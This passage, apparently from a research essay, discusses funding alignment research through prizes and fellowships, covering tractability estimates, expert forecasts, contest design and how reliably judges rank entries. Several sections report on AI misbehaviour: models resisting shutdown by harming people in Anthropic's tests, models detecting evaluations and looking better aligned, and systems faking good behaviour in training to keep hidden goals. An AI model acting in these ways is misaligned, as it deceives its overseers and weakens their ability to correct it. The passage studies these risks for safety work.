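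This does not mean that a typical outsider is better than a typical specialist, because the solvers chose which problems to attempt. Suppose 50 specialists and 1,000 outsiders read a problem. All 50 specialists enter and five succeed. Only ten outsiders enter, because only they notice that the problem resembles something they have already solved, and four of them succeed. The success rate is 40 per cent for the outsiders who enter and 10 per cent for the specialists. But if the company had paid one of the 1,000 outsiders, chosen at random, to try, it would have had a 0.4 per cent chance of success.

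The companies could also say what they wanted and test whether an entry worked. Their own specialists had presumably tried the standard methods, so a method from elsewhere had an obvious advantage. Alignment researchers often cannot state what a solution must do, and the missing method may not exist in any other field. The study is therefore most relevant to the parts of alignment that people can turn into precise problems, such as finding a faster way to compute something about a model. It provides very little evidence about who would be good at finding the right problem.

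### Known people and unknown people

Both the fellowship and a large open prize would bring outsiders into alignment, but they suit different people. A funder can make a direct offer only to someone it already knows of. It can ask that person what would persuade them to come, as Aaronson's readers asked him, and arrange leave, colleagues and an introduction to the field. A prize would give Tao little that an offer would not, and he would risk earning nothing.

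An open prize reaches people whom nobody would think to invite, such as the outsiders who came forward on InnoCentive. One reader of P.'s plan expected more from young people who had done impressive technical work but were much less busy and famous than Tao. A prize might find some of them, though a funder could also look for them through universities or competition results.

Another commenter on the plan described a way to combine the two approaches. A funder would promise $100 million to anyone who solved alignment and also pay 100 leading mathematicians and machine-learning researchers $1 million each to try for a year. If nobody succeeded, the funder would have spent $100 million on salaries, but some of the 100 might carry on for the prize. The salaries would remove most of the financial risk that keeps people from entering a contest. However, the funder would have to choose the 100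 before seeing any of their work on alignment, which a prize is supposed to make unnecessary.

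## How tractability is assessed

Tractability is how much a given amount of extra research would raise the chance of solving alignment. If another 1,000 person-years would raise that chance from 20 to 25 per cent, the gain is five percentage points. Hiring exceptional people or offering them a prize helps only if their work makes a solution more likely.

Difficulty is the total effort a solution requires, and a problem can be both difficult and tractable. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives the example of providing every child with a laptop. This would take a huge amount of work, but planners could estimate the cost fairly well, and more money would predictably buy more laptops.

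Verifiability is also separate from tractability, because a solution can be easy to check but hard to find. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover the primes from the product. A contest to find them would be easy to judge but might never have a winner.

Funders often consider tractability together with importance and neglectedness. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, shows how the three combine:

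value per dollar = (value / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort / dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. An extra million dollars doubles total spending in a field that has received one million, but adds only 0.1 per cent in a field that has received a billion. A small field can therefore offer good value even if its problem is no more tractable than others.

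### Estimating the chance of success

Nobody knows how much work alignment needs, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposed a way to estimate the gain from extra effort in such cases. He assumes a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and is then completely solved. Someone who cannot guess even the threshold's order of magnitude should think it about as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 20,000. This is a log-uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the threshold.

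Suppose people have spent effort *E* without success, and the problem needs at most *M*. The threshold must lie between *E* and *M*, and every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain it. Extra effort *D* therefore succeeds with probability:

ln((*E* + *D*) / *E*) / ln(*M* / *E*)

On a logarithmic scale, the top of the fraction is the range the extra effort covers, and the bottom is the whole range that remains. If *M* is 1,000 times *E*, about ten doublings remain, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Doubling all past effort covers one of them, so it has about a 10 per cent chance of success (ln 2 / ln 1,000).

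| Most the problem could need | Chance if total effort grows by 10% | Chance if it doubles | Chance if it grows tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times past effort | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| 100 times | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 1.4% | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.7% | 5% | 17% |

Kwa takes as a baseline a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem for each doubling of effort, and argues that most problems worth considering are within a factor of ten of this. If a problem were ten times less tractable, even a thousandfold increase in effort would have only about a 10 per cent chance of solving it. If it were ten times more tractable, one doubling would almost certainly be enough, and people seldom leave such an easy and important problem unsolved.

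### Where the estimate can go wrong

The most obvious weakness is that *M* is a guess. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum post, tries to put numbers on the scale. Its author asked AI models to estimate the work involved and got about 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe, and about 3.5 million for Apollo and the rocketry that led to it. For the work done on alignment so far, the estimates ranged from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. The models disagreed for reasons the author could not find, so all these figures are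 very rough.

If people have put 10,000 person-years into alignment and it needs at most 30,000, doubling the effort has a 63 per cent chance of solving it. If it might need as much work as the Apollo programme, the chance is 12 per cent. Raising the maximum further makes less difference, and one a thousand times as large as Apollo still gives 5 per cent. The formula is therefore most sensitive to the maximum, *M*, when somebody claims that the problem is nearly solved.

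Cotton-Barratt also assumes that a solution exists. A reader questioned this by asking how long one should expect to practise a spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this was a gap and said to multiply the result by the probability that the problem is solvable. That probability should fall as attempts fail. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a solution exists, and people then work through half the plausible range of difficulty, measured on a logarithmic scale, without finding one. That person should now be 67 per cent sure, and the 10 per cent chance of success from a doubling becomes about 7 per cent.

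The formula also treats all hours of work as equal. P versus NP suggests that correcting this can change the results substantially, although Cotton-Barratt thought it would not. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on that question in 55 years, less than engineers spent on steam-engine safety. The problem is hard because it seems to need a new idea that few people are equipped to find, so hiring 1,000 more engineers would not help. If alignment is similar, the right person may contribute a great deal in an hour and an ordinary researcher almost nothing.

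AI systems could make future hours of research more productive than past ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying amounts of human help, solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. If each new hour of alignment research produced as much progress as ten past hours, doubling the hours would raise the chance of success from 10 to 35 per cent in the example with *M* = 1,000*E*. But this gain would apply only to the kinds of work that AI systems can do well.

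Sometimes people also know that a solution cannot be close. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that when COVID-19 appeared, doubling vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. Similarly, researchers who can see several unfinished steps ahead should not expect the next month's work to produce a solution, whatever the formula gives.

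Finally, an assessment of tractability should account for the work other people will do anyway. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) warns against the common reasoning that, because the world is not on track to solve a problem and one big push would solve it, everything depends on joining the push. Suppose people have already put 10,000 person-years into a problem that could take up to 10 million in total, and others will add 30,000 before some deadline. A push that adds another 10,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of making the difference, compared with 10 per cent if nobody else were working. A 3 per cent chance may still justify the effort if the stakes are high enough.

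### Forecasts and track records

People who want a better estimate than one made from ignorance often ask experts. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

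To measure tractability, a forecaster has to give two estimates of risk, one with extra effort on alignment and one without. A single estimate doesn't show how much the extra effort would help. Dalrymple's lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so on his view more alignment research could remove at most 5 to 8 percentage points of risk. Someone else might give a high figure because they expect politics to go wrong whatever researchers find.

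Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, comes closer to this. He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent, and he thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. But his scenario also includes a lot of political effort, so it does not isolate the effect of extra research.

Another approach is to look at how long similar problems took to solve. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) found that about half of the conjectures it collected from Wikipedia were still unsolved 117 years after they were posed. At that rate, a conjecture has a 1.8 per cent chance of being solved in any three-year period. The sample is biased, because people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and may remember others because they are so hard. It also almost entirely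 predates AI systems that can prove new theorems. Most importantly, a conjecture is already an exact question, whereas much of the work in alignment is figuring out what question to ask.

The recent rate of progress is more direct evidence of tractability. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures its models' alignment. One AI system puts the model in a difficult scenario, such as a shutdown it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another system judges the transcript. The models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 did much better than those from May.

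Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which could make them look better aligned than they are. Leike's team removed a set of training data that had made one model more aware of tests. The model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned, so Leike thinks this awareness explains little of the improvement. He still calls the measure very imperfect.

These results show that the misbehaviour Anthropic can measure is tractable. They show much less about alignment as a whole because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, one part of a problem may account for nearly all its difficulty. Leike reports that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear right answers, even though its work on overseeing capable systems focused on them for much of 2025.

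Assessing tractability also requires comparing progress with the growth in effort. Cotton-Barratt gives a medical example: if spending on research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 per cent increase in effort adds 0.6 months of healthy life. Alignment has no comparable unit of progress. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that in 2025 the center made conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022, but an outsider cannot convert this into a share of the problem solved.

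### Repeated failure and exact parts

If separate attempts at a problem keep failing for the same reason, there may be a real obstacle. The clearest case is P versus NP, where mathematicians have ruled out three general approaches. This saves later researchers from trying them, but does not show that the question is unanswerable.

When an alignment approach fails, there is usually no proof that it had to, so how strongly repeated failures count against it depends on whether the teams worked independently. Suppose an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being workable and, if it is, each team has a 30 per cent chance of making it succeed. After ten independent failures, the chance that it is workable drops to 3 per cent. If all ten teams copied the same flawed starting point, their failures count as one, and the chance drops only to 41 per cent. Alignment researchers read the same forums and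 often train in the same programmes, so when their proposals share a weakness, as many did in a contest on eliciting latent knowledge, it may be partly because they think alike.

Researchers are also more hopeful about a problem once they can divide it into parts and state each one exactly. Several teams can then work at once, and outsiders can help without learning the whole field. However, the share of parts solved overstates progress if nobody understands the part that remains. Researchers also have to show that solving all the parts would solve the original problem, and they may find that they left out whatever made it hard.

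### Why informed people disagree about alignment

The most optimistic researchers expect trial and error to be enough. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can learn from many failures, because models improve gradually and no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take control.

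Leike is optimistic too, but says that alignment is still "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce. Under his plan, developers need only build an AI system that is as good at alignment research as people are, and that they can trust to do it. That system would then work on aligning vastly superhuman systems. The plan relies on people being able to judge the system's research, and Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that checking work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research.

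A commenter on his post thought this underestimates the danger of shared errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle error, with no independent group to notice it. Such errors would also be hard to isolate, because even routine programming involves many small judgements about what to measure and what looks odd enough to report.

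Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says that current models are "pretty well aligned" but that researchers have not yet faced the problems expected to make alignment hard. People can still check what the models do, and the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad intentions in their visible reasoning.

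Hubinger worries most about training AI systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. These tasks reward a system for gaining money and influence, and may turn it into an agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. If its goals differ from the developers', it has a reason to behave well during training so that they don't change its goals. Further training would then reward the good behaviour and leave the goals unchanged. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and he says that developers have hardly begun the kind of training that would test it. He thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, but doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP.

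Hubinger and Leike therefore disagree mainly about how far success with today's models will carry over to models that people cannot check. More success of the same kind will not settle this. A useful test would have to hide the right answer from the overseers or use the long-term training that Hubinger fears.

Researchers who expect theory to be necessary also start from the limits of testing. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that even huge numbers of tests may never reveal whether a very capable system would undermine human control, because the system may recognise the tests. ARC instead wants to use a system's internal workings to calculate what it will do.

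Some funders support theory as insurance. OpenAI relies mainly on releasing systems gradually and learning from problems, but in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), it says it funded the Alignment Project partly because today's dominant methods may not work on more advanced systems. The fund's portfolio includes projects in mathematics, economics and cognitive science. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), its staff and reviewers chose the projects from more than 800 applications, judging feasibility and the strength of the team as well as relevance. A funder who does not know which camp is right has good reason to support such a mix, so these grants are not evidence that theory is needed.

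The most pessimistic view is that no present approach addresses the core of the problem. A commenter on Kwa's post reported in 2022 that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, held this view and saw no promising approach. By early 2026, according to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, MIRI was putting less effort into mathematics and more into persuading people to pause AI development, which would allow more time to find one. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky still fears there will not be enough time for trial and error.

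If MIRI is right, 10 per cent per doubling is far too high. Kwa lists problems with no plan of attack among the cases where the usual estimate fails, and quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel or antigravity because nobody knew how to begin. If alignment is such a problem, more researchers following existing approaches would add very little, but a newcomer with a workable plan would be worth more than all of them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that alignment is probably not like this, because engineers in most fields achieve safety by adding many layers of precautions and rarely depend on one great discovery. Its guess is that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and will probably not be finished in time.

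Even people who think alignment is solvable may expect failure. In December 2025 the AI researcher Stuart Russell said that safe AI is possible, but that companies will not achieve it without regulation because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer". *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) disputes Hubinger's confidence that developers would succeed if alignment were only that hard, and argues that governments and companies first have to take the danger more seriously. A solution that developers have no time or reason to use would win a prize without making anyone safer.

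### Writing alignment problems for a contest

Some parts of alignment already have scores that a contest organiser could use now. Leike lists several, including how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model and how often safeguards stop a model that attacks them. But these scores exist because researchers know the right answers or can recognise bad behaviour, and that will stop being true once models do things that people cannot follow.

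A mathematical conjecture is the most exact kind of question. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC proposed a formal version of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. One apparent coincidence is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why this should be true, but have proved it only by assuming other unproved conjectures. ARC is interested in explaining surprising behaviour in neural networks.

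A prize for proving or refuting ARC's conjecture would have a clear winning condition, but a proof would not show how to find the explanation for a particular behaviour in a real AI system. Judging entries could still become a burden. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports Terence Tao's warning that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them.

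ARC came closer to its own central problem with the contest it launched in June 2026. It says that its earlier prizes were mostly for teaching purposes or for less central questions. Entrants receive a neural network with random weights and have to estimate its average output over random inputs:

average output = 𝔼[*M*θ(*X*)], where each entry of *X* comes from a standard bell curve

Here *M*θ is the network with weights θ. Entrants have a limit on computation, and the one with the smallest average squared error wins. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network many times and averaging the results. Halving the typical error this way takes four times as many runs. ARC hopes entrants can do better by calculating the average from the weights.

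This would matter for safety because sampling rarely finds rare events. If a system behaves dangerously on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. The contest is still several steps away from that case, because its networks are untrained and entrants estimate an average rather than search for rare disasters. ARC plans to solve the problem for random networks first and then work out how each step of training changes the answer. The first step is unfinished, because ARC's existing methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

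The contest's score also does not fully measure what the organiser wants. In *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, awarded at its own discretion, for the methods that most improve its understanding. It is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or code that a language model has optimised until it is hard to read, although all of these can improve a score. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a write-up of one entry, describes a blend of three parts calculation and one part sampling that reduced the error by about 25 per cent compared with its baseline.

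ARC warned at the start that entrants could cheat the program that counts their computations. The organisers have since tightened the rules on what entrants' code may do, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Even a contest with a numerical target therefore needs people to watch for cheating and decide which entries contain a useful idea.

Hubinger recommends more research on model organisms, where researchers know what is wrong because they caused it. One compromise would be for a contest organiser to train a model to pursue a hidden goal and pay whoever identifies it. This task is closer to the hardest part of alignment than estimating averages is, and judges could check answers immediately. But a goal that somebody knows how to plant may be much easier to find than one that arises unnoticed in training, and no organiser can prepare the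 correct answer in advance for the second kind.

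## What winning a contest reveals about ability

Judges in a contest score entries, but the organiser of a talent search wants to know how able the entrants are. A strong researcher can hand in a weak entry, and judges can underrate a good one. Such errors lower the correlation between scores and ability, written ρ, which is 1 if the scores rank people exactly by ability and 0 if they rank people no better than chance.

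Suppose that ability follows a bell curve among the entrants and so do the scores. In standard deviations from the average:

score = ρ × ability + √(1 − ρ²) × luck

Luck also follows a bell curve and includes the judges' mistakes. Part of any high score is probably luck, so someone who scores *s* has an expected ability of only ρ*s*. The winner has the highest of *N* scores, which gives:

expected ability of the winner = ρ × expected maximum of *N* draws from a bell curve

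With 200 entrants, the top score is expected to be about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and ability (ρ) is 0.9, the winner's ability is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the average entrant's, near the 99th percentile. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 1.4 standard deviations above, near the 91st percentile.

| ρ | Average winner of 20 | Average winner of 200 | Average winner of 2,000 |
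| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Better judging can therefore improve the result more than attracting more entrants. With ρ at 0.5, going from 200 entrants to 2,000 raises the average winner's ability from 1.4 to 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The organiser could get the same gain with the original 200 entrants by raising ρ to 0.63.

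How much better a winner is than the median entrant depends on σ, the spread of ability. If σ is 0.42, the estimate for research taste at AI companies, a winner 2.5 standard deviations above the median is 2.8 times as good as the median entrant, and a winner 1.4 standard deviations above is 1.8 times as good. If σ is 1, they are about 12 and 4 times as good.

The ability of individual winners also varies a lot around the average. With 200 entrants and a ρ of 0.5, the most able entrant wins only about 8 per cent of the time, and about 6 per cent of winners are less able than the median entrant.

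### How far experts agree about alignment research

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for an alignment contest. It depends on how accurately the judges assess the entries and on how well one entry reflects its author:

ρ = judges' accuracy × correlation between an entry's quality and its author's ability

Accuracy here means the correlation between a judge's scores and the true quality of the entries. Nobody knows the true quality, but agreement between judges helps us estimate their accuracy. If two judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the correlation between their scores is the square of their accuracy. If they share a mistaken belief, they will agree more than this, and the estimate of their accuracy will be too high.

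The best evidence on alignment research comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton at Anthropic built a test of whether AI models share experienced researchers' judgement. They took 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out questions that might have prompted them. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

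Baig and colleagues used the results to pick 92 pairs in which one proposal looked clearly better. For a pair to qualify, a researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and score them at least two points apart. Even for these pairs, researchers from outside that discussion favoured the same proposal only 77 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues use that figure as their estimate of expert accuracy on the test.

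Agreement was much lower before this filtering. When the researchers first scored the proposals, they agreed on which of two was better only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If scores follow bell curves, two judges whose scores correlate at *r* put a random pair in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Agreement of 53 per cent then implies an *r* of about 0.09 and an accuracy of about 0.3 for each judge, though the true figure could be zero.

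Discussion did not raise overall agreement with outside researchers, which was 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 per cent only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident. This is a problem for a contest because the organiser has to rank every entry, including those that leave judges unsure.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6 per cent both found it confusing, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Better reading and clearer writing could fix most of these. But more careful judging would not settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new situations, or the 21 per cent that came from giving different weight to importance, tractability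 and novelty.

The ten researchers may not be typical of the field, and they sometimes judged work outside their speciality. All the proposals came from one model, so they were probably more alike than the entries to an open contest. Judges would agree more about a whole set of contest entries, because the hopeless ones are easy to reject, but they would still have trouble choosing a winner from the best few.

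AI systems cannot yet judge research proposals reliably. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. An AI judge with this bias might score an entry that follows the contest brief closely above one with a better idea.

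Judges do better with finished papers. In 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent each of 882 submissions to two separate committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees made different decisions on 203 of them, or 23 per cent. Committees accepting the same number at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. The disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent if we ignore cases where a committee had marked its own decision as borderline.

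Most submissions fail, so these figures overstate how much the committees agreed on the good papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had found a similar result in 2014, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Assuming bell curves, the 2021 results imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the committees, which means each had an accuracy of about 0.75. This is far better than the 0.3 for a single researcher's first impression of a proposal, but it required several reviewers to read each paper in full.

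Even perfect judges would assess only the entry, which is an imperfect measure of the entrant's ability. In the physics data of Sinatra and colleagues, differences between authors accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in a single paper's impact, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. If contest entries were similar and judges had an accuracy of 0.75, the correlation between scores and ability (ρ) would be 0.32, and the winner among 200 entrants would on average be near the 81st percentile of ability. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because citations also depend on luck after publication, which judges can ignore.

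Programming contests provide a more direct figure. TopCoder, a company that develops software through contests, also runs regular ones in which a program scores the answers. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports a correlation of 0.58 between a contestant's score on one problem and their skill rating, which TopCoder calculates from past results. With a ρ of 0.58, the winner among 200 contestants would be near the 94th percentile in ability. However, the rating measures skill at this kind of contest and may be a worse guide to skill in longer projects.

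TopCoder does not rely on one result. If luck is independent each time, the average score over *k* problems correlates with ability at:

ρ√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ²)

If the score on one problem has a correlation (ρ) of 0.58 with ability, the combined score on five problems has a correlation of 0.85, and the top scorer among 200 people would be near the 99th percentile of ability. Companies including Google and Microsoft have encouraged some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating. A funder looking for talent might therefore learn more from a series of small contests than from one grand prize, which measures each entrant only once.

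### How rivals affect effort

In many economic models of contests, the organizer does best by limiting entry, in some cases to two competitors. Each additional rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so the others have less reason to work hard. But when nobody knows which approach will succeed, an additional rival also makes it more likely that someone will find one that works.

Boudreau and colleagues used TopCoder's contests to measure both effects. Contestants compete in groups of up to 20 and have 75 minutes to solve three problems. Group sizes in the data varied, mostly between 15 and 20, because the number of entrants rarely divides evenly and some people who sign up do not appear. They compared groups of different sizes that worked on the same problem, allowing for differences in skill, using 9,661 results from 645 problems.

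| Effect of one more rival, in points | Average score | Top score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems from one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems that combine several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding five rivals lowered the average score of about 283 points by about 8 per cent. The effect on the top score across all problems was too small to distinguish from zero, because the extra chances of a high score roughly made up for each contestant's lost effort.

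The balance depends on the kind of problem. One problem, from a single area, was to find how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. It has a standard solution, and 82 per cent of the 264 answers were correct. Another, about the chance of scoring in a basketball game, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On problems like the second, extra competitors raised the top score slightly.

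Alignment is much more like the basketball problem, which favours open entry if the aim is a solution. But the same uncertainty is a disadvantage when the aim is to find talent. Boudreau and colleagues found that the top-rated person in a group was less likely to win when a problem combined more areas, although this result was not statistically significant. If it is right, winning is weakest as evidence of ability on the problems where a crowd helps most.

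These contestants were deciding how hard to concentrate for 75 minutes, while someone considering an alignment contest may be deciding whether to give up a year's salary, and could react much more strongly to a large number of rivals. Money may also matter less at TopCoder than elsewhere. Extra rivals had about the same effect in contests without cash prizes, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance when they offered cash. Contestants cared about their public ratings and the jobs those ratings could lead to.

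The loss of effort varies with skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests with cash prizes. When the number of rivals rose, the weakest contestants' performance hardly changed, most others did worse, and roughly the top 5 per cent did better. The weakest have little chance of winning however many rivals they face. People in the middle lose the most from another close competitor, while the best can stay ahead by working harder.

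This helps a talent search, because the difference in effort widens the gap between the best people and everyone else. However, the study varied the number of rivals, and their strength may have a different effect. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti cite earlier research in which people performed worse against a much better opponent, or "superstar". Announcing that Terence Tao had entered a contest might therefore discourage other contestants, even if the publicity attracted spectators.

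### Ability, free time and familiarity

A win may show that someone is able, but it may also show that they had time to spare or already knew the subject. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally able. Ana is between jobs and spends 200 hours on her entry, while Ben has a full-time job and two small children and spends ten. Ana will probably win. A less able entrant who has been reading about alignment for three years might beat them both.

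These advantages can greatly lower ρ. If ability accounts for half of the variation in the quality of entries, and free time and familiarity for a quarter each, the correlation between quality and ability is √0.5, or 0.71. With judges whose accuracy is 0.75, ρ is then 0.53. These shares are illustrative, but a contest with fairly good judges could end up near the 0.5 row of the first table in this way.

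Familiarity has some value to a recruiter, because someone who has read about alignment for years without pay is probably interested enough to stay. But a newcomer can catch up on the reading, and a salary can give Ben the time he lacks, so neither familiarity nor free time is strong evidence of how good people will be after a few years in the field.

TopCoder gives all contestants the same 75 minutes and shows nobody the problems in advance, which limits how much extra time or preparation can help someone win. An alignment contest could copy this, but 75 minutes is too short to test research taste. Contests that run for months can test it, but some people will put in far more hours than others.

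Organisers can also choose questions that need little background. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* offered money for ways to present alignment, in a planned talent search, to able school and university students who had not studied machine learning. AI Alignment Awards, a contest launched in 2022 with money from Coefficient Giving, was also aimed mainly at newcomers. It asked for essays of up to 500 words on either corrigibility or goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

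Familiarity with earlier work must have helped even here. Entrants who proposed a way to make systems corrigible had to explain how it addressed the difficulties described in a 2015 paper. An early version of the rules, which the organisers later replaced, gave a quarter of the marks for understanding the problem and another quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. Both skills are useful in a researcher, but they come more easily to people who already know which proposals have failed.

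An organiser could instead measure improvement. Everyone would submit a first entry, receive the same reading and some criticism, and then submit a revision. The improvement would depend less on what people knew at the start. But the measure would be noisy, since luck affects both entries, and someone whose first entry was excellent would have little room to improve.

### Who stays away

The winner's percentile is relative to the people who entered, so it means little if the most able people stayed away. Those with good jobs have the most to lose by entering. Judging by the prizes AI Alignment Awards later paid, its 118 entries were worth an average of about $340 to $990 each. That would pay for two to five hours of work by someone earning $400,000 a year, or roughly $200 an hour. A student who values their time at $15 an hour could justify spending 23 to 66 hours. Strong entrants have better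 odds than this, but the gap between high earners and students remains.

Prizes can include busy people by rewarding work they would do anyway. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises more than $100,000 in retroactive prizes for research done during the year, and researchers do not have to apply. The organiser reads forums and research papers and also accepts suggestions. However, this approach can find only people who already publish, so it is unlikely to reach a mathematician who has never written about AI.

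For people without savings, small, dependable payments reduce the risk of working for nothing. Under its early rules, AI Alignment Awards promised at least $1,000 to every entry that scored 85 or more in the first round, up to a total of $500,000. Suppose an entrant has a 40 per cent chance of reaching that score and a 5 per cent chance of also winning another $10,000. The entry is worth $900 on average and has a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing. A 5 per cent chance of a single $18,000 prize is worth the same on average, but leaves a 95 per cent chance of earning nothing.

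Fast feedback also saves entrants time, because someone who learns within a week that an idea has a fatal flaw can drop it before spending three months on it. AI Alignment Awards planned to judge entries as they arrived, which makes such feedback possible. But quick replies take up judges' time, and few people in the field are qualified to give them.

Staged rounds use experts' time better. Suppose 200 people each submit a short entry, and scores on these entries correlate with ability at 0.5. The most able entrant has only about an 8 per cent chance of coming first but nearly a 40 per cent chance of being in the top ten. If the organiser pays those ten to work for several weeks, and the results correlate with ability at 0.8, the final winner will on average be about 2.1 standard deviations better than the average entrant, which is close to the 98th percentile. If the short entries alone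 decided the winner, the figure would be 1.4. Experts have to study only ten people closely.

Most of the experts interviewed for MATS recommended spotting people with new research ideas by having several experts talk with them over weeks, and the second round resembles this. Paying finalists also lets people without savings continue. It helps people with good jobs less, because they still have to complete the first entry in their spare time and then get leave for the second.

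### Whether insiders should judge

The choice of judges can also discourage people from entering. AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry, and its website listed Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth as judges. A commenter called Jan skimmed their publication records and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among the four. Jan expected them to judge well, but thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take it seriously.

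Samuel Bowman, a machine-learning researcher, agreed. He thought that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy to established researchers", even if the decisions were fair. He expected the damage to offset much of the good the contest did. He was helping to run another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and admitted that it raised some of the same worries, but he thought its more exact criteria, larger and more varied panel, and outside reviewers reduced them.

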